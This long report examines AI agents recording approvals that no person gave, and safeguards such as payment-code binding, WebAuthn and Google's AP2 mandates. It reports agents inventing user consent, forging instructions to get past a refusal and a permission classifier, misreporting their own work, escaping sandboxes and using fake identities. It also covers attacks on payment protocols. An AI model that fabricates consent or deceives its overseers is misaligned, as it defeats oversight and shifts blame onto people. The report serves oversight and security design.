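Audits matter most where errors go unchallenged. A law firm may spot a false quotation within days, but many patients will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal. An outside auditor could pick 500 of the 300,000 denials at random and have doctors decide them again from the full files, without seeing the original decisions. At ten minutes each, this would take about 83 hours, less than Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000. If 25 of the 500 were wrong, the auditor could estimate that about 9,000 to 21,000 of all the denials were wrong.

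## AI agents that reported approvals no one gave

An AI agent can report approval from a person who made no decision, which makes the record a fabricated sign-off. By contrast, the lawyers who filed invented cases and the doctors who denied claims in batches did sign their names. Several users of coding agents described fabricated approvals in 2026, and Anthropic found examples in its own monitoring. Chatbots have also promised money on behalf of companies that had not agreed to pay it.

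### "Please deploy"

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article he was writing and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five, then generated a message that said the errors were intentional and ended "Please deploy", and published the article without fixing them. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied that he had written the message. It then fixed the errors and published again, so no real harm followed. Dwyer had been running coding agents with permission checks switched off, so he was not prompted for approval before the article was published (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*).

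In a second incident, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, saying that the results were good enough and that he would look up the missing routes himself. This ended a task he still wanted done.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a similar case from Reddit, in which Claude generated an instruction to "tear down" a user's H100, an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. Another user published a full transcript in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress and treated its own question as approval.

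In a case that Young posted on an online forum, the agent generated a reply that appeared to come from the user, approving a commit and a change to the agent's standing instructions. The user interrupted to say he had not typed it. This time the agent accepted the correction, acknowledged that the message had only appeared to be his, and made no changes.

These accounts are good evidence that the fault exists, because they come from separate users and one includes the whole conversation. They can't reliably show how common it is because, as Dwyer points out, people may notice an invented instruction only when it leads to something they didn't want. A developer who would have approved the action anyway has little reason to check who gave the approval.

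### Product software or model?

The software around a language model gives it the conversation as one long text, with markers that separate what the user typed from what the model generated and what its tools returned. Dwyer first suspected that Claude Code's software was labelling some of the model's output as the user's. The model would then treat that output as an instruction and keep attributing it to the user.

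The other explanation is that the model treats its own text as the user's. As Young notes, language models learn to continue text of any kind, including a user's side of a conversation. After a question such as "Shall I commit this?", the most natural continuation is an answer. If the model writes that answer itself, it may go on as though the user had replied, even though the software has labelled everything correctly.

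Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not for months, which would fit a temporary fault in Claude Code's software. But after his April article, readers reported similar confusion with other products and models, including on ChatGPT's website, and a fault in Claude Code can't explain those cases. Some reports suggested that the confusion happens in long conversations, close to the limit of how much text the model can process at once.

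*XYEval* (2026) found that when researchers gave coding agents misleading advice in the user's name, the agents often presented it as their own idea. This is a related confusion in the opposite direction: the agents took credit for an idea attributed to the user. The rate at which they claimed ideas as their own more than doubled, as counted by an AI model. The study did not test whether agents make up a user's consent, but it suggests that they can lose track of where an idea came from.

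Neither of Dwyer's articles includes a response from Anthropic. In January he hoped the company would fix the fault and publish an explanation, but thought it probably would not. Anthropic has described a different bug in an engineering post. Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so the model continued with less and less memory of why it was acting. Several human and automated code reviews had missed the bug. It shows that product software can disrupt a model's view of its own conversation, but Anthropic does not list confusion about who was speaking among the symptoms, which were forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

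A fault in the model would explain more of the reports than a fault in the software, though both could exist. Someone could settle an individual case by checking the session's raw log to see which label the software gave the disputed message.

The answer also affects whether auto mode would help. If only the model has mistaken its own "yes" for the user's, the classifier would not see that "yes", because it doesn't read the agent's commentary. If the software has labelled the "yes" as a user message, the classifier would see it, and it would look like real consent.

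### Approvals that went beyond what the user said

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Claude provides stronger evidence, because the company could check the approvals Claude reported against what users had typed. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes several cases in which the model reported an approval that no one had given.

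In the most serious case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, a deletion that would free computing power the model's experiment needed. The model supplied a made-up quotation in which the user appeared to lift a limit on deletions, and the check accepted it. According to Anthropic, the user did send an approval message, so they may have agreed to something, but the model replaced whatever they had agreed to with wording that suited the task.

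In another case, a user told the model to "post" a code review. An agent working under the model refused to post it without a direct order from the user. The model then wrote an instruction in the user's name, adding that the user had written the review personally and did not want to be asked again. The user had said neither of these things, and auto mode blocked the action. In the reasoning that Anthropic quotes, the model considers that its text might pass for the user's own instruction, so simple confusion about who had spoken is an unlikely explanation here, though it remains plausible in Dwyer's case.

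*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the rule that an approval covers one exact effect, never a goal. Under this rule, a user who says "post" has approved posting the review, but not other actions that would help get it posted.

In a third incident, Anthropic had a model count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. The model reported that a user, whose name it had invented, had praised its work, and it reset the count to zero. Anthropic classes this behaviour as erratic but fairly harmless. However, in a system that calls for help after ten unanswered alerts, the same mistake could prevent the call.

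### What "fewer than 0.01%" covers

Anthropic reports that these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). This figure covers more than false approvals. It also includes behaviours such as working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, and only some of the cases involved overstating what the user had authorised.

False approvals must therefore make up an even smaller share of all completions. But most completions don't need anyone's approval, so this share is of little help in judging how far to trust an agent when approval is required. If one completion in 1,000 reached a check that asks for the user's consent, for example, 0.01% of all completions would equal 10% of those that do. The true rate could be far lower, but the published figure is also consistent with a rate close to 10%.

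Matching figures for two models don't show that they misreport approvals equally often, because the figures can cover different behaviors. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic gave "fewer than 0.01%" for a group of behaviors that included attempts to get around network restrictions and to access a service illegitimately.

Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 probably gets around restrictions less often than the earlier Mythos 5, but may be slightly more inclined to distort a user's intent when instructing other agents. Any increase in distortion could come from changes to Anthropic's safeguards and instructions rather than from the model. In simulated tests, Fable 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. These tendencies could reinforce each other when agents direct other agents, because one could overstate an approval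 and the next could accept it.

Later models seem to respect limits better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its given boundaries. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Most could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1.

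That is a large improvement, but a model could stay inside its sandbox and still misquote its user. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did that it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real work harder to predict.

### Promises in a company's name

A chatbot can also invent an institution's consent. In May 2026 a user of Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, complained that it had misled him about the fee for a flight refund, which was 40% of the ticket price. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that Doubao promised him 600 yuan (about $90) and produced a "compensation agreement". No payment arrived, and Doubao later said that an AI can't transfer money. The user wrote on social media that he had sued on 12 May, after Doubao assured him that he could win without a lawyer. The report of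 a lawsuit is based only on his post.

A Chinese court had already ruled on a very similar promise. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist, according to *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026). When he challenged the answer, the chatbot stood by it and promised compensation if it was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* reports that the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan and suggested taking the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

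The chatbot's text had the form of an agreement, but nobody at the company that provides the chatbot had agreed to it. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the ruling as meaning that an AI-generated promise of compensation is not a promise by the company.

Air Canada lost a comparable dispute and had to honour what its chatbot had said, as Nover recounts in *Keeping your promises*. In 2022 the chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after flying, although the airline required passengers to apply beforehand. The laws differ, and someone who asks an airline's own website about its fares has a much better reason to rely on the answer than someone offered 100,000 yuan by a general chatbot. Even where the company has to pay, a record stating that it approved the offer is still wrong.

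The Hangzhou promise is well documented because a court examined it. But these cases were conversations with consumers, and the companies could deny having agreed. They don't show that an invented document would get through an organisation's internal approval process, where the reader may have no reason to ask whether it is genuine.

### When nobody was asked

Many incidents that people describe as false approval involve no claim of approval. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view.

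Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that no user data had been mishandled. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, also reports Meta's defence that a footer labelled the post as a bot's and that the agent had only answered a question. This defence plays down the agent's part, because others saw the answer before the engineer could check it. But the footer did help keep the record accurate, because anyone investigating could see that a machine had written the advice, and the post did not claim that an engineer had approved it.

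On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on a training task spent someone else's cryptocurrency on a test network, where the coins have no monetary value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model considered whether this was acceptable, decided that the funds were effectively abandoned, and did not mention their source in its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September. The model acted on its own judgement without the owner's permission, but it did not report that the owner had agreed.

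In other cases a person did give permission but did not understand how much it covered. Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Robb had chosen "Always" when asked for permission, but thought Muse would still check with him about offers. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer. It would have been accurate to log that Robb allowed this type of action, but not that he accepted this offer.

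Agents have also tried to deceive real reviewers. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, one agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities in a later simulated test.

Mint reports that, by May 2026, METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, but it does not report how many involved an invented approval. That number would be useful because limiting an agent's access does not expose invented approvals.

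### Why an invented approval is worse than a missing one

A missing approval can easily do more harm than an invented one in a particular case. The Meta incident exposed sensitive data, while Dwyer's agent published some typos. A fair comparison uses the same action for both. Suppose the shop's agent tries to keep backups for 30 days instead of 90, once with no approval on record and once with an invented approval from the head of the platform.

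| Stage | No approval on record | Invented approval on record |
|---|---|---|
| The system checks for approval before running the change | It stops the change | It runs the change |
| An auditor compares the month's changes with the approvals | Any change that ran appears as an exception | The change counts as properly approved |
| The shop needs a deleted copy | Managers ask why the agent could act alone | Managers ask the head of the platform why she approved it |

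A working approval gate blocks a change when the required approval is missing. If an AI agent invents that approval, the gate lets the change through as designed, as the check on deletions did at Anthropic. Every later step that relies on the gate then goes wrong too. A second reviewer who sees the owner's acceptance may look less carefully, and a system that sends reminders about pending decisions will stop sending them.

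Invented approvals are harder for an auditor to find than missing ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in a month, and 20 of them have no genuine approval. If the approval record is blank for all 20, comparing the changes with the records finds every one. If five of the 20 have an invented approval, the comparison finds only the other 15. To find those five among the remaining 985 changes, the auditor would have to ask the people named as approvers whether they gave approval. A random check of 50 changes has only about a 23% chance of including any of the five, and the auditor would need to check about 440 to have a 95% chance.

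A simpler safeguard is to send everyone a daily list of the approvals recorded in their name, through a channel that the agent can't reach. It works only if people read the list and remember what they approved. A developer who clicked through 200 prompts yesterday may not know whether a particular approval was theirs, so approval fatigue makes invented approvals harder to detect.

The same uncertainty affects who is blamed. On Sterz and colleagues' account, someone who never saw the proposal is not responsible for it, yet the record names them as the person who decided. Dwyer knew that he had not typed "Please deploy", but a manager with only the agent's report would have concluded that he had.

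An invented approval may also cost the customer money. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, the chief executive of Nametag, who says that banks hold customers responsible for what an AI does once the customer has authorised it to act. Nametag sells identity checks, so Painter benefits if the problem sounds serious. But if a bank does treat a recorded authorisation as decisive, a customer whose AI invented one would have to prove they never gave it.

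An agent has to ask for approval to find out whether the person agrees, because reviewers often know something that the agent does not. An agent that predicted the backup expert's consent from its own summary would have been confident and wrong. An invented approval may be harmless for a trivial commit that the person would have approved anyway.

Young raises the more troubling possibility that a model could generate its user's permission to skip a test, and so take a shortcut without appearing to disobey anyone. This habit could grow stronger if training rewards the model for finishing the task and nobody checks where the permission came from. No evidence shows that this has happened. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, and the company's system card describes the cases as attempts to complete the user's task. But a model could learn to invent permission without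 having a hidden plan.

### Labelling approvals by machines

AI reviewers may be better than people at some of this work. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Requiring a human decision on every command might make a company less safe, so it seems odd to object when software approves something.

Fabricated sign-off is objectionable because the record misstates who approved the change. If a classifier accepted the change, the record can include that fact, the classifier's version, the rules it applied, the information available to it, and that no person reviewed the change. Each log entry needs this detail because a manager reading it a year later may not know whether the developer was using auto mode.

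Accurate labels also make an AI reviewer easier to correct. Suppose the shop's classifier accepts 3,000 changes in three months, and engineers then discover that a version used for two weeks misread dates. If the log shows which version accepted each change, they can recheck just the 400 that version accepted, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If every approval is logged under the name of the engineer on duty, they have to recheck all 3,000, which takes 500 hours. With labels, the company can also compare the error rates of human and machine approvals and judge whether the classifier should keep approving changes.

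A person still has to answer for the decision to rely on the classifier. The head of engineering might approve its use for low-risk changes after seeing its error rates, and the record should name her for that decision but not as the reviewer of each change. The same distinction would have helped with Robb's keyboard, where the log could have recorded his standing permission and its date instead of his acceptance of a particular offer. If a person accepts a change on an AI reviewer's recommendation, the log should record both decisions and their order.

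Some organisations will have a reason to keep these labels vague. If a law or contract requires a qualified person to decide, as California's SB 1120 does for denials of care, an organisation that truthfully records "approved by software" admits that it did not follow the rule. A company that demands more human reviews than its staff can do creates the same temptation.

Labels are also only as reliable as whatever writes them. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. If it had succeeded through a shared administrator account, the log would have shown a legitimate-looking grant without showing who had asked for it or whether anyone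 had approved it. The article warns that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. Similarly, an agent that can write "approved by a person" in the log can record an approval no one gave, so a system the agent can't write to has to create that entry.

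## Payment approvals tied to a person and an exact transaction

Online payments in the EU already depend on a kind of approval that an agent can't produce by writing "approved" in a log. When a customer sends money and the bank has to confirm who is paying, the approval takes the form of a code that works for that payment only. The requirements come from Article 5 of a 2018 EU regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*:

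- the payer knows the amount and who will receive it;
- the code is specific to that amount and that payee;
- the code the bank accepts corresponds to what the payer originally agreed to;
- any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The regulation calls this dynamic linking. Banks must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage. A thief who steals the code for a €50 payment to a bookshop can't use it to pay anyone else, whereas a stolen password might let the thief pay anyone.

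### An invoice whose bank details change

Suppose the shop from the backup example has an agent that prepares payments to suppliers. On Monday the agent reads an invoice for €18,400 from Larsen Shelving, and the finance manager approves the payment on her phone. On Tuesday an email that appears to come from Larsen gives a new bank account number, and the agent puts it into the payment. The supplier, invoice and amount stay the same.

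An approval system could stop this payment as follows:

1. On Monday, payment software writes a structured description of the payment: Larsen Shelving, account ending 3310, EUR 18400.00, invoice 2291, approval number 60418, valid until Friday at 17:00. The format is fixed because "18.400" means eighteen thousand four hundred in Germany but a little over eighteen in Ireland.
2. The software computes a hash of the description, a short code like the digest in the backup contract.
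3. The manager's phone builds its display from the same description. If the agent wrote the display, it could show her one account and have her sign for another.
4. She confirms, and the phone signs the hash with a private key stored inside it. The bank has the matching public key, which can check her signatures but can't create them. The agent may have access to the accounting system and even her email, but it can't use the key.
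5. Before paying, the bank computes the hash again from the payment it is about to make. The account number now ends in 9052, so the hash doesn't match the one she signed, and the bank refuses.
6. The bank also refuses if the approval has expired or if it has already used approval 60418. Without this last check, an agent that retried after a network error could pay Larsen twice on one genuine approval.

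If the description names only "Larsen Shelving" and the software looks up the account number when it makes the payment, the hash will still match on Tuesday and the money will go to the wrong account.

According to *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, an answer from the European Banking Authority, the EU regulation does not specify how to identify the payee. The code may include part of the account number or none of it, as long as the bank meets the four requirements. A bank could meet them by storing the approved account number and checking the payment against it before paying. A company that builds its own approval gate would do better to include the full number in the code.

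None of this helps if the false email arrives on Sunday, because the manager then sees the wrong account number on Monday and signs it, and every later check passes. Her signature is good evidence that she approved a payment to that account, but not that the account belongs to Larsen. The review contract therefore needs a check outside the payment system, such as phoning Larsen on a number from an old contract whenever the account differs from the last one the shop paid.

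### From a touch to an understanding

Many websites let people log in with a passkey or a physical security key, using a standard called WebAuthn. The latest version, the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026), distinguishes several claims that the phrase "approved by a person" can combine. The table applies them to the invoice and adds the signed payment details.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
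|---|---|---|
| A touch on the device | Somebody interacted with it | Who that was |
| A PIN, fingerprint or face match | Someone able to unlock the key did so | Which person, if several can unlock it |
| A signature over details that trusted software displayed | That person confirmed while those details were on the screen | Whether they read the details |
| A correct answer about the payment | They had some of the relevant information | Whether they understood the rest |

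The bank can't tell exactly who unlocked the key. W3C notes that several people may enrol fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. If the finance manager's assistant can unlock her phone, the assistant can approve the €18,400 payment and the record will name the manager. That is a fabricated sign-off by this report's definition, even though the signature is cryptographically valid.

W3C defines consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". A device can record a touch or a fingerprint as a sign of this consent, but it can't confirm that the person read or understood anything. Some lawyers, for example, sign briefs they haven't read.

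*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants organisations to confirm who is using an account. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* describes authentication intent, meaning that the person responds explicitly to each request. A face match may not show intent, because a phone's front camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else, so the person then also has to press a button. This is meant to make it harder for malicious software to use someone's key without their knowledge, and an agent running on the manager's computer could likewise do this.

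However, intending to prove who you are is different from agreeing to a particular payment. Gervais makes this distinction in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* and argues that products should show which of the two they have established instead of labelling every successful check "human-approved". Gervais runs a technology company and the article is an opinion piece, but the argument follows from the definitions in the two standards.

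NIST has also rejected a common type of approval prompt, in which a code appears on two devices and the person taps "approve" if the codes match. People may tap without comparing the codes, and attackers exploit this by sending repeated requests until somebody approves one to make them stop. NIST now requires the person to transfer the code from one device to the other, for example by typing or scanning it. It also bans email for this purpose, which makes sense for payment approvals too if an agent can read the manager's inbox.

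Typing a random code shows that the manager is taking part, but it gives her no information about the invoice. The shop could instead ask her for the last four digits of Larsen's account from an earlier bank statement. On Sunday's fraudulent version, she would find 3310 on the statement and 9052 on the screen. Jarmak recommends this kind of question tied to evidence, but it works only if the manager doesn't copy the answer from the approval screen.

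For prompts sent to a second device, NIST allows ten minutes to respond and allows each code to be used only once. Those limits apply to proving identity. Approval for an invoice due in three weeks must last longer, so the shop could give the manager ten minutes to answer the prompt and put a separate payment deadline in the signed description.

### Signing what the screen showed

WebAuthn on its own doesn't ensure that the details on the screen match the data the device signs. A bank could put the payment details into a field called the challenge, which normally holds a random value that prevents old signatures from being reused. But the standard doesn't define how to display those details, so a dishonest website could show €18 while the device signed for €18,400.

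W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) proposes a way to close this gap. The browser displays the payment details itself and includes them in the signed data, where the website's code can't alter them. The bank then compares each field with the transaction it expects. If a merchant tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but has the browser show the customer $1, the bank can see that the signed amount doesn't match. In an ordinary online purchase, the bank has to trust the merchant to show the right amount.

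The proposal identifies the payee by name and web address, which suits a card purchase but would not reveal a change to Larsen's bank account. It also includes a testing mode in which the browser simulates a person accepting the payment details. If an agent could turn that mode on, the manager might unlock her key without seeing the details. A company that lets agents control a browser should therefore collect approvals on a separate device. The document was still a draft in July 2026.

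### Google's signed mandates

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to apply similar methods to purchases made by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for that basket. Each contains a hash of the same basket, signed by the merchant, so the agent can't use a payment mandate for one basket to buy another.

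If the user is present, the agent assembles the basket and passes the mandates to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, which displays them and collects the user's approval. No language model may operate the trusted surface or handle its messages, so the agent does not control the screen on which the user decides. The phone in the invoice example likewise builds its own display.

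A user can also leave the agent to buy something later. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The process then has three stages:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and signs an "open" mandate that states the conditions and names the agent's own key.
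2. When the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket with its own key.
3. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and compare the basket with the user's conditions. They return signed receipts.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A merchant can also require the user to come back and confirm if it isn't sure it can supply what the user wants.

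According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the user is present. AP2 is therefore most useful when the user is away, but the evidence of consent is also weakest then because the user never sees the final basket.

### Permission given in advance

A user who gives an agent standing permission to use an account has not consented to every purchase the agent makes with it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines telling an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the retailer that the user granted weeks earlier. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the payment service's shows the charge, and the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

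AP2 could prevent this purchase if the retailer required it. The protocol requires a merchant to receive a checkout mandate before completing a sale, and a user who asked the agent only to search would not have signed one. Retailers that accept an ordinary login would still let the order through.

A milder form of this problem arises when the user does sign conditions. Suppose the agent buys the shoes for $95 from a seller with a misleading listing, and a poor copy arrives. The price was below $100 and every signature is valid. The user agreed to a price limit and a description, but might have rejected this seller at a glance. Matt Robb had the same kind of problem when Muse accepted an offer for his keyboard.

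*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness in AP2 version 0.2. The mandates protect the details of a purchase once someone has signed them, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that led the agent to choose it. An attacker can therefore mislead the agent before anyone signs, without tampering with the signatures. The study lists 48 threats and rates eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences, in a test system they built. The results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a bank or retailer.

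A series of valid steps can also produce a result the user never authorised. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of events that break a stated security rule. They assumed the agent might choose the wrong service, change details or repeat requests. Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. These are gaps in the protocols, not thefts, and the researchers tested only ten of them beyond the formal models, using working code and other executable checks.

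An agent could use one open mandate to buy a pair of shoes from each of two shops. Each shop would see only one purchase under $100, which is what the user allowed. AP2 forbids the agent to create overlapping mandates until it has received a receipt reporting an error, but this rule is not enough because it relies on the agent's obedience, and the protocol also treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment company that handles both purchases is better placed to notice that the mandate has already been used.

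The protocol's developers have dealt with some of the criticism. After researchers found that the first version was vulnerable to replay attacks, in which someone reuses a genuine mandate, version 0.2 added defences against them. Jiang and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all four protocols, and several issues were still under investigation or repair when the paper was published.

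Luitel objects that AP2 neither assigns the loss when a purchase goes wrong nor specifies how long companies must keep the records. The specification leaves dispute resolution and record-keeping out of scope, and the documentation describes the mandates as evidence to help payment networks determine who is accountable. That is a reasonable limit for a technical protocol, but a customer with a complete set of valid signatures may still not know whether they will get their money back.

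AP2's records can at least show whether the user confirmed the final purchase or the agent made it under an earlier permission. When the user is away, the agent's key signs the final basket, so a log can label the purchase as an action under that earlier permission, as Gervais recommends.

### Adoption, and NIST's work on agents

More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The payment processor Worldline covers AP2 in its developer guidance, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, where two working groups are continuing to develop it.

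Although companies support AP2, Aviv and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no complete public deployment was available to test, so they built their own. The x402 protocol, which Jiang and colleagues also studied, lets software pay for web services, with more than 75 million transactions reported in 30 days. Agents and other programs are evidently making payments already, but the total does not show how many a person approved.

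NIST has begun work on a broader version of the problem with a February 2026 draft concept paper on how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how to keep records that others can verify. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of ‘accountability vacuum’ with rise of autonomous AI agents* reports that the paper treats linking an agent's actions to a human in the loop as a core requirement. The article mostly presents the views of iProov, which sells identity checks.

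According to Luitel, NIST plans to start with agents that work inside organisations, because organisations have more control over them and can see more of what they do. It has left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The initial scope would cover the shop's invoice agent within the shop's own systems, but not a shopping agent that deals with an unfamiliar retailer. In August 2026 NIST was still reviewing public comments, so the paper set no requirements.

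The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's request to the outcome across different companies.

### When the proposal is too long for the screen

A payment is unusually easy to show someone because the amount, payee and account number fit on a phone screen and describe most of what will happen. A hash can identify a 300-page document as reliably as an invoice, but a person can't check 300 pages on an approval screen.

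Banks face a small version of this problem when a customer approves many payments at once. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that the payer must be able to check the list of payees, and that the authentication code must cover every payee in the batch. Nobody can add or replace a payee after the approval, but the payer can approve the batch without opening the list.

Suppose the shop pays 400 employees, and the agent changes two account numbers before the finance manager approves the batch. The total is correct, so a screen that shows only the total gives her no reason to object. Checking every line at five seconds each would take 33 minutes. If the payment software compares the batch with last month's and puts the two changed accounts at the top, she can phone both employees in less time. The comparison has to come from software the agent can't alter.

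The same division between a complete hash and a short display could work for other proposals:

| Proposal | What the hash covers | What the reviewer sees first | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | The full change and the settings it will run with | The permissions it alters and the data it would delete, from a dry run | Whether the code is correct and needed |
| Research paper | The manuscript, data and code | The main claim, and the assumptions and experiments behind it | Whether the conclusion follows |
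| Court brief | The brief and copies of the cases it cites | Each claim beside the passage that is meant to support it | Whether the passage does support it |

This method suits code less well than payments. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, but an unchanged file may behave differently if a database or another program has changed since the review. The system should therefore repeat the dry run just before execution to check that the change would still have the same effect.

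In research, the expert should sign the manuscript's hash together with a short statement of what they checked. Readers can then see which version the expert read if an AI-generated proof later changes, and a company can't present a check of one lemma as approval of the entire paper.

Long documents also change often, and if every corrected comma voids the approval, reviewers will probably approve the repeat requests without reading the document again. One solution is to give each section its own hash, so that an edit to section 12 voids only that section's approval. But a new definition in section 1 can change the meaning of section 12 without altering its text. The system would therefore have to record which sections depend on which, and require a new review of every section the edit affects.

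Gervais suggests testing such a gate by approving one action and then trying to carry out a different one. In the example, an employee approves sending a confidential file to an outside adviser. The tester then tries to change the recipient, swap the file, widen the access, use the approval after it expires, and use it twice. The system should refuse each attempt. The tester should also try the fallback for someone who has lost their phone, because if a message from the manager's email account is enough, an agent that can send email from that account can get approval without the manager's key.
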